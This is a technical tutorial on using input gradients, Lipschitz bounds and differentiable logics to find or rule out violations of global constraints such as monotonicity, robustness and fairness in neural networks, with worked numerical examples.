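# Using input gradients to find where a neural network breaks a constraint on its whole input domain

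## Constraints over a whole input domain and what an input gradient measures

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the fields of a loan application or the readings of an aircraft's sensors, and returns one or more numbers. Engineers fit it to a finite set of examples and then use it on other inputs. Some requirements have to hold on all of those inputs too. For example, a rise in income alone should not worsen any applicant's credit score. This is a global constraint, a requirement that applies to every input, or every pair of inputs, in a stated domain.

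Constraints over a whole input domain are hard to check because the domain usually contains infinitely many inputs. The input gradient, the rate at which an output changes as each input changes, takes little compute to calculate and can suggest where a network might break a constraint. A search program can follow the gradient from an ordinary input towards a violation, and any violation it finds proves that the network breaks the constraint. If the search finds none, the network may still break the constraint elsewhere, and proving that it doesn't requires other methods.

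### Local and global constraints

The network is a function f with input domain X. In most of the literature, X is a box, meaning that each input variable has a minimum and a maximum permitted value. *Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) gives the example of an income predictor whose input for weekly working hours ranges from 1 to 100. The choice of domain matters because a network may stay within an output limit on one box but exceed it on a larger one.

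The networks are mostly stacks of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by fixed weights, adds constants, and applies a simple non-linear function to each result. This function is usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

Verification research has mostly dealt with constraints around single data points. Local robustness requires every input within distance ε of a data point x₀ to receive the same class as x₀. The expected class is known, so running the network once on a nearby input shows whether the constraint fails there. Boetius and Leue (2023) point out in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* that these neighbourhoods cover the domain only sparsely. They give no guarantee for an input far from all the known ones.

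Requiring local robustness across the whole domain can make a classifier useless. If any two inputs within distance ε of each other had to receive the same class, every input in a box would have to receive the same class, because steps no longer than ε connect any two points in the box. Boetius and Leue describe two alternatives. One limits the change in the numerical scores instead of the class, and the other makes special rules for inputs near the boundary between classes. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) requires two nearby inputs to share a class only when the network classifies both with high confidence.

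### Three families of global constraint

The simplest global constraint limits the value of an output:

f(x) ≤ c for every x in X.

For example, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, studied 45 prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance, which take in the speed and course of an aircraft and of any nearby intruder and issue advice to the aircraft. They proved, among other properties, that the advice is never "clear of conflict" when the intruder is sufficiently close and on a collision course. In the formula, X is the set of such encounters, f(x) is the lead of "clear of conflict" over the best competing advice, and c is zero.

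Slope limits restrict how the output changes. Monotonicity in input i requires

f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ and all other inputs are equal.

According to Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, regulators impose monotonicity on credit scoring, insurance pricing and parts of clinical decision support, so that a risk score must not fall when a risk factor rises. It is essential that the other inputs are held fixed, a condition that *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) lists separately. Boetius and Leue leave this condition out of their formula, which makes the constraint far stricter. Any two points with the same value of input i would need equal outputs, so the output could depend only on input i.

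For a differentiable function on a box, monotonicity is equivalent to a statement about single points, on which Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, base their method:

∂f/∂xᵢ ≥ 0 at every x in X.

A Lipschitz bound is also a slope limit, but it covers every direction at once:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ K·‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′ in X.

The smallest K that satisfies this is the Lipschitz constant of the network on X.

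Pair limits compare the outputs for two related inputs. Global robustness requires

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ whenever ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, for all x and x′ in X.

Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, use adaptive cruise control as their example: in similar surroundings, the controller's actions should not differ drastically. Individual fairness compares people who differ only in a sensitive attribute such as gender or race. Zhang and Sun separate the sensitive features s from the remaining features x and require

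f(x, s₁) = f(x, s₂) for every x and all s₁ and s₂.

The families overlap, because monotonicity and Lipschitz bounds also compare two inputs. Under a Lipschitz bound, the permitted change shrinks to zero as the two inputs approach each other, which is why the bound has a counterpart in derivatives. Global robustness permits a change of δ at any distance up to ε, so a network's output may change very steeply over a short distance and still satisfy the constraint. A Lipschitz constant of at most δ/ε is therefore sufficient for global robustness but not necessary. Whether individual fairness has a counterpart in derivatives depends on the definition. Wurm treats the older version, under which similar people should receive similar results, as a Lipschitz condition. The version that Zhang and Sun use often involves a switch between categories, which a derivative can't describe.

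### The input gradient, computed by hand

The input gradient ∇f(x) is the vector of derivatives of one network output with respect to each input, while the weights stay fixed. For a small change d in the input,

f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·d.

In a ReLU network this is exact as long as no unit switches between zero and positive, because the network is then a linear function of its inputs. The domain is divided into flat-sided regions, or polytopes, and the gradient is constant inside each.

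A small network from Athavale and colleagues is convenient for a calculation by hand. It has two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), f = h₁ + h₂.

At the input (0.8, 0.3), the sums inside the two hidden units are 1.1 and 0.5, and the output is 1.6. To find the gradient, we work backwards from the output. The derivative of the output with respect to each hidden unit is that unit's output weight, which is 1. A ReLU multiplies the derivative by 1 if its sum is positive and by 0 if its sum is negative. Both sums are positive here, so both derivatives stay at 1. Multiplying them by the input weights and adding the results gives 1 + 1 = 2 for x₁ and 1 − 1 = 0 for x₂. The input gradient is therefore (2, 0), so a small increase in x₁ raises the output by twice as much, and a small change in x₂ has no effect.

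At (0.3, 0.8) the sums are 1.1 and −0.5, so the second unit now contributes nothing, the output is 1.1, and the gradient is (1, 1). On the line x₁ = x₂ the second sum is zero (at the corner (0, 0) both sums are), and the derivative does not exist. Liu and colleagues count a unit at zero as active, so their formula gives (2, 0) at a point such as (0.5, 0.5). A program that counts the unit as inactive gives (1, 1) there.

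In a network of any size, backpropagation computes the value at every unit in one forward pass, then multiplies derivatives from layer to layer by the chain rule in one backward pass. Boetius and Leue describe the network as a graph of computations in which the inputs and the weights are both starting points, so the backward pass can compute derivatives with respect to either. At (0.8, 0.3), the derivatives of the output are 0.8 and 0.3 for the input weights of each hidden unit, and 1.1 and 0.5 for the two output weights. Training multiplies weight derivatives like these by the derivative of the error measure and uses the results to adjust the weights, while the example stays fixed. A search for violations uses the derivatives for the inputs to change the input while the weights stay fixed.

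The local slope is the size of the input gradient, which depends on how one measures distance between inputs. If distance is the largest change in any single input, every input can change by the full amount at once, so the local slope is the sum of the absolute derivatives. In the small network, this sum is 2 on both sides of the line x₁ = x₂. If distance is straight-line distance, the local slope is the length of the gradient vector, which is 2 where x₁ is larger and about 1.41 where x₂ is larger. In general, the local slope is the gradient's size in the norm dual to the one for distance, which gives the fastest possible change in output per unit of distance.

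### Violation margins, falsifiers and verifiers

A search for violations tries to reduce the violation margin, a number computed from the outputs that is negative exactly where the constraint fails. For an output limit, the margin is c − f(x). For monotonicity, it is f(x′) − f(x), where x′ is the input with the higher value in feature i. For global robustness, it is δ − |f(x) − f(x′)|.

A class label has no useful gradient because it jumps from one value to another, so Boetius and Leue work with the scores behind the labels. For each class, they find its smallest lead over any other class in any of the runs being compared. The margin is the largest of these values, and it is negative when no class has the highest score in every run. They also show how to join two copies of the network, one for each member of a pair, into a larger network whose only output is the margin. This turns a constraint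 on pairs into a limit on the output, and backpropagation gives derivatives with respect to both members of the pair.

A counterexample is a concrete input, or pair of inputs, that breaks the constraint. Suppose the small network has to satisfy f(x) ≤ 1.8. At (0.8, 0.3) the margin is 0.2 and its gradient is (−2, 0), so raising x₁ lowers the margin. At (0.95, 0.3) the output is 1.9 and the margin is −0.1. The constraint must hold for every input, so this one input shows that the network violates it, and anyone can confirm this by running the network once. Fukuda and colleagues note that a candidate pair from an approximate analysis may be a false alarm, and that running the actual network on the pair shows whether the violation is real.

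If the limit is 2.5, the same search finds no counterexample, because the constraint holds: the output never exceeds 2, which it reaches where x₁ = 1. A falsifier is a program that searches for counterexamples, and it proves nothing when it finds none. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no counterexample exists in the domain, often by calculating bounds on the output. For this network, Athavale and colleagues use a standard method to calculate that the output lies between 0 and 3. This range is correct but too wide to prove that the output never exceeds 2.5.

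A check can therefore end in three ways, which *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) labels verified, falsified and unknown. The tool in this tutorial typically first searches for a violation with projected gradient descent (PGD), a series of gradient steps that stay inside the domain, and attempts a proof only if it finds none. Unknown results are not rare. Zhang and Sun cite a fairness study by Biswas and Rajan in which 19 of 25 classifiers broke the constraint and the other six remained undecided.

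### Why passed tests do not amount to a proof

Varying one feature at a time can miss a violation of monotonicity. Liu and colleagues trained a network on COMPAS, a dataset of recidivism risk scores, with a penalty against non-monotone behaviour in four of its 13 features. When they varied each of the four features separately for one person in the data, the output moved in the right direction every time. But they found a violation by changing features together. The separate checks covered only inputs that differed from that person's data in one feature, and the violation lay elsewhere in the domain.

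Adding more tests does not solve the problem. Suppose a tester checks the limit of 2.5 on the small network at 1,001 evenly spaced values of x₁, combined with any finite number of values of x₂. Three extra hidden units can add a triangular bump, 1 high and 0.0008 wide, strictly between x₁ = 0.999 and x₁ = 1. At every tested point, the enlarged network has the same output as before and, where the gradient exists, the same input gradient. But its output at the top of the bump is almost 3, which is above the limit. Any finite set of tests leaves gaps in a continuous domain, so a bump can be added between the tested points in the same way.

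Test results can prove a constraint only when combined with another fact that rules out such bumps. One such fact is a complete list of the linear regions. The original small network has two regions, with gradients (2, 0) and (1, 1). Neither gradient has a negative entry, so these two calculations prove that the network is monotone in both inputs. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) applies the same idea to larger networks, using an algorithm that visits every region in the domain and checks the signs of the coefficients. This can require too much computation, since n units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive units, and each network in the study by Katz and colleagues had 300 units. A proven limit on the slope can also rule out the bump. The bump's sides have a slope of about 2,500, whereas the original network's slope is 2, so a proven Lipschitz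 constant of 100 would be enough.

### The direction of a search and the size of a slope

For an output limit, the gradient of the margin shows which way to move the input to look for a violation, but the size of the slope is weak evidence of whether one exists. The small network has a local slope of 2 and stays within the limit of 2.5 everywhere, while a network with a constant output of 3 has a slope of zero and breaks that limit everywhere.

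A Lipschitz bound limits the size of the slope. If K = 1.5 and distance is the largest change in any single input, the slope of 2 at (0.55, 0.2) is too steep. The inputs (0.5, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.2) on either side confirm this, because their outputs differ by 0.2 and the bound allows only 0.15. Theorems about slopes establish when a steep point guarantees that such a violating pair exists. Monotonicity instead depends on the sign of one entry in the gradient, so even a shallow slope breaks it if the output falls as the input rises.

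Searching for the steepest point is harder than searching for a high output, because the gradient of the slope is a second derivative, which is zero inside a linear region of a ReLU network. In the small network, the slope at a point where x₁ is larger than x₂ contains no information about where the next region begins or how steep it is. A falsifier can avoid this problem by comparing the outputs of two inputs, as the margins for monotonicity and global robustness do. A verifier can treat the derivatives as outputs. Li and colleagues explain how to append the steps of the backward pass to the network's computation graph, so that the verifier can compute guaranteed bounds on the derivatives as it would for any other output.

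## Proofs that connect steep slopes to violations

A steep slope at one input proves that a network violates a global constraint only for some constraints. If the slope exceeds K at even one input, the network breaks a Lipschitz bound of K. For global robustness, a steep slope is necessary for a violation but not sufficient. As the previous section showed, the size of the slope alone does not show whether a network violates monotonicity or an output limit.

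### Lipschitz bounds

Suppose a network f has a derivative at an input z inside the domain, and the local slope s at z is greater than K. By the definition of the dual norm, there is a direction v of length 1 in which the output rises at the rate s. The average rate of change over a step of length t in that direction approaches s as the step shrinks:

[f(z + tv) − f(z)] / t → s as t → 0.

For a small enough step this ratio is above K, so z and z + tv are a violating pair.

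The right direction depends on how one measures distance. The small network from the previous section, f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), has gradient (1, 1) at (0.3, 0.8). If distance is the largest change in any single input, its local slope there is 2. With K = 1.5, the bound allows the output to change by at most 0.075 over a distance of 0.05. Raising either input alone by 0.05 raises the output by 0.05, but raising both by 0.05 raises it by 0.1, which breaks the bound.

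In a ReLU network the step does not have to be tiny, because the ratio stays at s until the path leaves the linear region. Within that region, a step of length t changes the output by (s − K)t more than the constraint permits, so a longer step gives a larger violation, which rounding errors are less likely to mask.

The reverse argument, that a network with no slope above K satisfies the bound, requires a convex domain. A convex domain, such as a box, contains the straight segment between any two of its points. In a ReLU network, the segment from x to x′ crosses a finite number of linear regions. Within each region, the output changes by at most the local slope times the length of the segment there. If no slope is above K, these changes add up to at most K·‖x − x′‖. For a smooth network, the mean value theorem gives the same result, because at some point on the segment the rate of change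 along it equals the average rate between the two ends.

Together, the two arguments prove an equality:

Lipschitz constant of f on X = ess sup of ‖∇f(x)‖* over x in X.

Here ‖·‖* is the dual norm, and ess sup is the essential supremum, the smallest number that the local slope exceeds at most on a set of zero volume. The definition ignores such sets because a ReLU network has no gradient at its kinks, the inputs where a unit switches between zero and positive. By Rademacher's theorem, the inputs where a Lipschitz function has no derivative have zero total volume.

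*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives the equality for smooth functions and straight-line distance. *Lipschitz Bounds and Provably Robust Training by Laplacian Smoothing* (Krishnan, Al Makdah and Pasqualetti, 2020) uses it to make a training problem tractable by replacing a constraint on every pair of inputs with a limit on the gradient at almost every input. For a falsifier, the equality means that if a network breaks the bound, its slopes exceed K throughout some region of positive volume, and any input in that region leads to a counterexample. The region may still be too small for a search to find.

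### Kinks and the Clarke Jacobian

At a kink, mathematicians replace the missing gradient with a set of gradients. The set contains every limit of gradients taken at inputs that approach the kink and where the network is differentiable, along with all weighted averages of those limits. For a single ReLU at zero, the nearby derivatives are 0 and 1, so the set is the interval from 0 to 1. For the small network at (0.5, 0.5), the nearby gradients are (2, 0) and (1, 1), so the set is the line segment between them. A network with several outputs has a Jacobian, a matrix with one gradient per row, and the corresponding set of matrices is called the Clarke Jacobian.

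Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, extend the equality to networks with kinks and with several outputs. The Lipschitz constant is the largest norm of any matrix in the Clarke Jacobian over the whole domain. Kinks never raise this maximum, because a weighted average of matrices can't have a larger norm than the largest of them. *LipBaB* (2021), which describes a method for computing exact Lipschitz constants, concludes that the calculation can skip points without a derivative. This leaves a finite number of cases, because all inputs that activate the same units share one Jacobian. *MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem* (2024) uses this fact to bound the constant. The averaging argument also works for monotonicity, since an average of non-negative derivatives is non-negative.

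Software can still return a wrong slope at a kink. Backpropagation needs a single number for the derivative of a ReLU at zero, and PyTorch and TensorFlow use 0. Jordan and Dimakis give the example

I(x) = 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

which equals x for every input and so has a slope of 1 everywhere. At x = 0, PyTorch sets both ReLU derivatives to 0 and returns a slope of 2. A falsifier that tested a Lipschitz bound of 1.5 with this number would report a violation that does not exist. The sign can be wrong too. The formula −x + 2ReLU(x) − 2ReLU(−x) also equals x, but its computed derivative at zero is −1, which looks like a violation of monotonicity. Running the network on two inputs on either side of zero exposes both errors.

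Both formulas cause trouble because their two ReLUs switch at the same input. Jordan and Dimakis rule out such coincidences by defining a class of networks in general position. In a network with d inputs, the points at which any k chosen units are all zero must form a finite union of flat pieces with dimension d − k. When d = 1, this means that no two units may be zero at the same point. For a network in general position, backpropagation always returns a member of the Clarke Jacobian, whichever value between 0 and 1 the program uses as the derivative of a ReLU at zero. The networks outside this class have zero volume in the space of all weights, so ordinary training is unlikely to produce one. Hand-built networks can fall outside the class, as can networks in which pruning has set some weights to exactly zero.

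### Monotonicity

For monotonicity in input i, only the sign of ∂f/∂xᵢ matters, so even a derivative of +1,000 is consistent with the constraint. If the derivative at z is −0.01, a small enough increase in xᵢ alone lowers the output, and z and the new input form a violating pair. Conversely, if the derivative is never negative, the output cannot fall along any segment on which only xᵢ rises. The proof adds up the changes region by region, as for a Lipschitz bound.

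How far an output drops depends on the width of the falling stretch as well as its slope, so steepness alone does not measure how serious a violation is. An output that falls with a slope of −0.01 over an interval of length 1 drops by 0.01. With a slope of −100 over an interval of length 0.00001, it drops by only 0.001. If engineers accept drops of up to 0.005, only the gentle slope breaks the relaxed constraint. A negative derivative at one point is then not enough to prove a violation.

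On a box, the derivatives for single features also cover changes in several features at once. Suppose a network should be monotone in four features and an input raises all four. Raising them one at a time leads to the same final input, and every intermediate input stays inside the box. If the output is lower at the end than at the start, it fell during at least one of the four steps. Liu and colleagues found a violation on COMPAS that involved a joint change in several features. If that change raised every feature involved, at least one feature had a negative derivative somewhere on the path that raises them one at a time.

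### Domains with gaps

Take a domain made of two intervals, from 0 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 1, and the network

f(x) = 1 − 5[ReLU(x − 0.4) − ReLU(x − 0.6)].

The output is 1 on the first interval and 0 on the second, so the slope is zero at every input inside the domain. But the inputs 0.4 and 0.6 are 0.2 apart and their outputs differ by 1, so the Lipschitz constant is 5. The network also violates monotonicity, but no permitted input has a negative derivative because the output falls only in the gap between the intervals. Jordan and Dimakis state their theorem for any open set, but they prove it by adding up derivatives along the segment between two inputs. This proof requires a convex domain, and the example shows that the equality can fail without one.

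A connected domain can have the same problem if the shortest path inside it between two nearby inputs is a long detour. García-Bravo, Ikonen and Zhu (2025), in *On infinity thick quasiconvexity and applications*, study when bounds on slopes still limit differences between outputs. The essential condition is that any two nearby points are joined by a path inside the domain that is at most C times as long as the straight-line distance between them. If this holds for all pairs, the Lipschitz constant is at most C times the steepest slope. For an L-shaped domain and straight-line distance, C is √2, so a verifier could still use a slope bound after multiplying it by about 1.41.

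One of their examples is the plane without a strip that is 2 wide and extends endlessly to the left. No single C works for all pairs of points there, because two points on opposite sides of the strip can be little more than 2 apart while the path around its end is arbitrarily long. A function with slopes of at most 1 can therefore have very different values at the two points. *Extensions and approximations of Banach-valued Sobolev functions* (2022) describes a disc with a slit of zero width along one radius, on which a function can equal 1 just above the outer part of the slit and 0 just below it. Inputs that are arbitrarily close then have outputs 1 apart, so no Lipschitz constant exists. A neural network's output can't jump like this, because the network's formula also applies to the excluded inputs, but it can change very steeply across a narrow gap.

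Such domains arise when a rule excludes some combinations of inputs, or when an input takes only whole numbers. With whole numbers, a steep slope at one point doesn't even prove that a violating pair exists. An income predictor may have a steep slope at 40.5 working hours but give the same output for 40 and 41 hours. The gradient can still guide the search, but a falsifier has to compare outputs at permitted values.

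### Global robustness

Suppose two inputs in a convex domain violate a global robustness constraint with distance ε and tolerance δ. Their outputs differ by more than δ over a distance of at most ε, so the average rate of change between them is greater than δ/ε. By the mean value theorem, a smooth network has a slope above δ/ε somewhere on the line segment between them. In a ReLU network, at least one linear region on the segment must be steeper than δ/ε, since an average cannot exceed all the slopes being averaged.

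This is why a Lipschitz constant of at most δ/ε is sufficient for global robustness. It also means a falsifier can search only pairs whose connecting segment crosses a region steeper than δ/ε.

A steep region does not guarantee a violation. Let ε be 0.01 and δ be 0.5, so that δ/ε is 50. Suppose a network with one input has a slope of 100 over an interval of width 0.001 and is flat everywhere else. Its outputs for any two inputs differ by at most 0.1, which is less than δ, so the network satisfies the constraint even though its steepest slope is twice δ/ε.

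To prove a violation from a steep slope in a ReLU network, we also need to know how wide the steep region is. If the output rises with slope s over a distance w in one direction, the outputs at the two ends differ by s·w. The two ends form a violating pair when w is at most ε and s·w is greater than δ. With a slope of 100 and a tolerance δ of 0.5, the steep region has to be more than 0.005 wide.

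For a smooth network, a limit on curvature can take the place of the width. Suppose the gradient, measured in the dual norm, changes by at most M per unit of distance. Starting from an input with slope s and moving in the steepest direction, the rate of increase after a distance t is still at least s − Mt. Adding up this rate over the full distance ε gives

rise in output ≥ sε − Mε²/2.

The rise is certain to exceed δ if

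s > δ/ε + Mε/2.

The end point must lie inside the domain, but a step in the opposite direction works equally well. If there is room for a step of ε/2 in both directions, using the two points those steps reach as the pair reduces the last term to Mε/4.

With M = 1,000 in the example above, the sufficient slope is 50 + 5 = 55, so one input with a slope of 100 proves a violation. In a smooth version of the narrow rise, the slope must climb from zero to 100 and return to zero within a width of 0.001, so M must be at least 200,000. The sufficient slope is then at least 1,050, and a slope of 100 no longer proves a violation. A ReLU network with kinks has no finite M because its gradient jumps at them, so a falsifier has to use the width of the region or compare the two outputs directly.

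### Output limits and the exclusion radius

For an output limit f(x) ≤ c, a proven Lipschitz constant turns one test into a statement about a neighbourhood. Let m = c − f(x) be the violation margin at a tested input, and let L be the Lipschitz constant. For any other input x′,

f(x′) ≤ f(x) + L·‖x′ − x‖,

so the output stays within the limit as long as ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ m/L. This distance is the exclusion radius of the test.

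Both linear regions of the small network have a local slope of 2 when distance is measured as the largest change in any single input, so L is 2. At the centre of the box, (0.5, 0.5), the output is 1, so a limit of 2.5 gives a margin of 1.5 and an exclusion radius of 0.75. No point of the box is more than 0.5 from the centre, so this one test proves that the limit holds on the whole domain.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, apply the exclusion radius to classifiers. The margin m is the predicted class's score minus another class's score at the tested input, and L is the Lipschitz constant of that score difference. They compute m/L for each competing class, and the smallest result is a distance within which the classifier keeps its prediction. They picture the score difference as a curve confined to a double cone, whose tip is at the tested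 input and whose sides have slopes of L and −L. The cone cannot reach zero before the exclusion radius. If L is valid only within a distance R of the tested input, the guarantee ends at R even if m/L is larger.

A classifier can also calculate this radius each time it makes a prediction. In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) add an output that means "no prediction". The classifier gives this output whenever the Lipschitz bounds do not guarantee the same class within the chosen radius. A radius of ε/2 ensures that no two inputs within ε of each other receive different classes. If two such inputs did, the point halfway between them would lie within ε/2 of both, and the original classifier would have to give it both classes. The constraint therefore holds over the whole input space by construction, provided that the Lipschitz bounds are correct. However, a loose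 bound makes the classifier refuse more inputs than necessary.

The exclusion radius does not depend on the slope at the tested input, and that slope is a poor guide to how near the limit is. It can be zero at the worst violation, because a smooth output that reaches its maximum inside the domain must have zero gradient there. Otherwise, a small step would raise the output further. The maximum can have a non-zero gradient only at the edge of the domain, as in the small network, whose output is highest where x₁ = 1. A search for steep slopes instead of high outputs could therefore move away from the worst violation.

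### A narrow tent

The following network, with one input between 0 and 1, makes these differences concrete:

f(x) = 120[ReLU(x − 0.59) − 2ReLU(x − 0.60) + ReLU(x − 0.61)].

The output is 0 up to x = 0.59, rises with a slope of 120 to 1.2 at x = 0.60, and falls back to 0 at x = 0.61. If the limit is 1, the output violates it from about x = 0.5983 to x = 0.6017, which is 0.33% of the domain. The sloped part covers 2% of the domain.

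If a tester draws 200 inputs at random, the probability that at least one lands on a slope is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. The probability that at least one lands in the violating region is 1 − (299/300)²⁰⁰, or about 49%. On a slope, the gradient points toward the top, so a search that follows it in short steps from these 200 inputs finds the violation about twice as often as random testing. Random testing would need about 1,200 inputs to reach 98%.

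The advantage depends on the step length. From 0.592, a search with steps of 0.001 reaches a violation at 0.599 after seven steps. With steps of 0.005, the search moves to 0.597, where the output is 0.84, and then to 0.602, where the output is 0.96. The slope at 0.602 points left, so the search returns to 0.597 and alternates between the two inputs without finding the violation. In the flat 98% of the domain, the gradient is zero, so it gives the search no direction.

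The worst violation is at the kink at 0.60, where the Clarke set contains every number from −120 to 120, including zero. The slope is just as steep at 0.591, where the output is only 0.12. So steepness doesn't distinguish a harmless point at the foot of the tent from a violation near the top.

Whether the tent's steep slopes indicate a violation depends on the constraint. Under a Lipschitz bound of 100, every input on either side of the tent leads to a violating pair. If the output must never fall as x rises, only the right-hand side breaks the constraint. If outputs may differ by up to δ = 1.25 for inputs within ε = 0.02 of each other, the tent is allowed even though its slope of 120 is far above δ/ε = 62.5, because no two outputs differ by more than 1.2.

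A proven Lipschitz constant of 120 would let a tester find the violation without relying on luck. Where the output is 0, the margin is 1 and the exclusion radius is 1/120. Sixty tests at 1/120, 3/120 and so on up to 119/120 would prove the limit if every output were 0. But the tests at 71/120 and 73/120 fall on the tent and return 0.2, so their exclusion radius is shorter and three gaps remain. One more test in each outer gap closes it. The middle gap is exactly the violating region, because the sides of the tent are as steep as the Lipschitz constant allows, so any test inside it finds a counterexample. With ten inputs instead of one, the same spacing would require 60¹⁰ tests, about 6 × 10¹⁷. Practical methods instead bound slopes over whole regions. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) does this for the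 Clarke Jacobian.

### Logits, probabilities and class labels

A classifier has more than one output whose slope one could measure. It first computes a score for each class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the class label is the class with the highest probability. With two classes, the probability p of the first class depends only on z, the lead of its logit over the other one:

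p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

By the chain rule, the slope of p is the slope of z multiplied by p(1 − p). This factor peaks at 1/4 when p = 0.5 and shrinks rapidly as the classifier becomes more confident. At z = 10 it is about 0.000045, so a slope of 100 in z becomes a slope of 0.0045 in p. The class label has a slope of zero everywhere except at the boundary between classes, where it jumps.

Luo and colleagues prove that the exact Lipschitz constants are 1/4 for this function and 1/2 for softmax, measured in straight-line distance. Earlier papers had used 1 for both. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves the softmax value for every p-norm, the family that includes straight-line distance and the largest single change. The constant limits how steep the probabilities can be when the logits have a given steepness. It doesn't limit how steep the logits can be, so a network with nearly flat probabilities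 can still have very steep logits.

Slopes of individual logits can mislead as well. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so two logits can each have a slope of 100 while the difference between them stays constant. Weng and colleagues therefore use the Lipschitz constant of the difference. Leino and colleagues first add the Lipschitz constants of the two logits, which is safe but can be far too cautious, and then give a tighter version based on the difference.

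Some constraints on logits have an equivalent form in probabilities. The limit p ≤ 0.9 is equivalent to a limit of about 2.2 on the lead z, so both have the same violating region. Monotonicity of p is equivalent to monotonicity of z, but not of a single logit, because the first class becomes less probable if its logit rises and the other rises faster. For Lipschitz bounds and global robustness, the same number gives a different constraint in logits than in probabilities. A rise in z from 10 to 20 breaks a tolerance of 1 in logits but changes p by less than 0.00005.

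The choice also affects how much a test proves. Suppose the lead is 6 at some input and its Lipschitz constant is 100. The exclusion radius for a change of class is then 6/100 = 0.06. Measured in probabilities, the margin above 0.5 is 0.4975 and the constant is at most 25, so the exclusion radius is only about 0.02. The choice can matter even more for a falsifier. At a lead of 20, single-precision arithmetic rounds the probability to exactly 1. A falsifier that calculates p(1 − p) from the rounded value gets a gradient of zero, while the gradient of the lead still gives it a search direction.

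## Experiments that search for a single violating input

When a constraint consists of a single comparison, such as f(x) ≤ c, a falsifier can reduce the violation margin, but many requirements combine several comparisons. *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) gives an example for DroNet, a network that steers a drone from camera images. If the predicted probability of collision is at most 0.1, the steering angle must stay within 5 degrees of straight ahead.

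### Turning a constraint into a loss

Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, translate such combinations into a loss, a number that is zero exactly where a condition holds and positive everywhere else. The main rules are:

- t ≤ t′ becomes max(t − t′, 0).
- t = t′ becomes |t − t′|.
- t ≠ t′ becomes a positive constant where the two terms are equal, and zero elsewhere.
- "A and B" becomes the loss of A plus the loss of B.
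- "A or B" becomes the loss of A multiplied by the loss of B.

A sum of non-negative losses is zero only if all of them are zero, while their product is zero if any one of them is. DL2 has no separate rule for "not", so it rewrites "not (t ≤ t′)" as t′ < t, which means t′ ≤ t and t′ ≠ t. It also has no rule for "if A then B". *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) explains that DL2 treats this as "not A, or B".

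A falsifier wants the constraint to fail, so it translates the negation. "If A then B" fails where A holds and B does not. With p for the probability of collision and s for the steering angle in degrees, DroNet breaks the rule where

p ≤ 0.1 and (s > 5 or s < −5).

Leaving out the constants for exact equality, the loss is

max(p − 0.1, 0) + max(5 − s, 0) · max(s + 5, 0).

At p = 0.3 and s = 2, this is 0.2 + 3 × 7 = 21.2. At p = 0.05 and s = 6, it is zero, and the network has broken the rule.

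Translating the constraint itself into a loss and then trying to raise that loss would not work. For f(x) ≤ c, the loss is max(f(x) − c, 0), which is zero wherever the constraint holds, so the gradient would be zero until the search had already found a violation.

### Where the loss misleads the search

Between −5 and 5 degrees, the product in the DroNet loss equals 25 − s², which peaks at s = 0. Its slope there is zero, so when the drone flies straight ahead, the steering part of the loss gives the search no direction.

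A loss that sums several terms is hard to minimise when the terms have different scales. At s = 4, the DroNet loss falls by about 8 per degree of steering, while varying p over its whole range changes the loss by less than 1. Fischer and colleagues describe the same problem for a loss that adds a distance between images to a logit, in which a gradient method greedily reduces one term and not the other. They remove conditions that concern only the input, such as a box or a maximum distance from an image, from the loss and enforce them by projection. In one query on small colour images, this removed 6,144 comparisons that only kept pixel values in range, leaving 11 terms in the loss. Conditions on outputs have to stay in the loss, but dividing each term by its typical range makes their scales comparable.

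A limit on the largest change in any pixel has a different defect, because its gradient involves only the pixel that has changed most. Fischer and colleagues replace this limit with a separate one for each pixel and report much faster searches.

Equality constraints are worse for gradient search. For the individual fairness constraint f(x, s₁) = f(x, s₂), the loss for the negation f(x, s₁) ≠ f(x, s₂) is a constant where the outputs are equal and zero elsewhere, so it has no useful slope. Even a rounding difference also counts as a violation. Requiring the outputs to differ by less than a tolerance δ solves both problems.

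DL2's loss also stops falling at the first violation, so it can't distinguish a slight violation from a severe one. The alternative in *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* (2024) keeps the sign. It comes from signal temporal logic, a language for requirements on quantities that change over time, and it translates "the outputs differ by at most δ" into δ minus the difference. Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025), in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the rules for combining such margins: "and" takes the smaller value, and "not" reverses the sign. For DroNet this gives

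max(p − 0.1, 5 − |s|),

which is negative where the rule fails, apart from ties at exactly p = 0.1. At p = 0.3 and s = 2 the margin is 3, and its gradient comes from the steering angle alone. The search ignores p until the steering term has dropped below 0.2.

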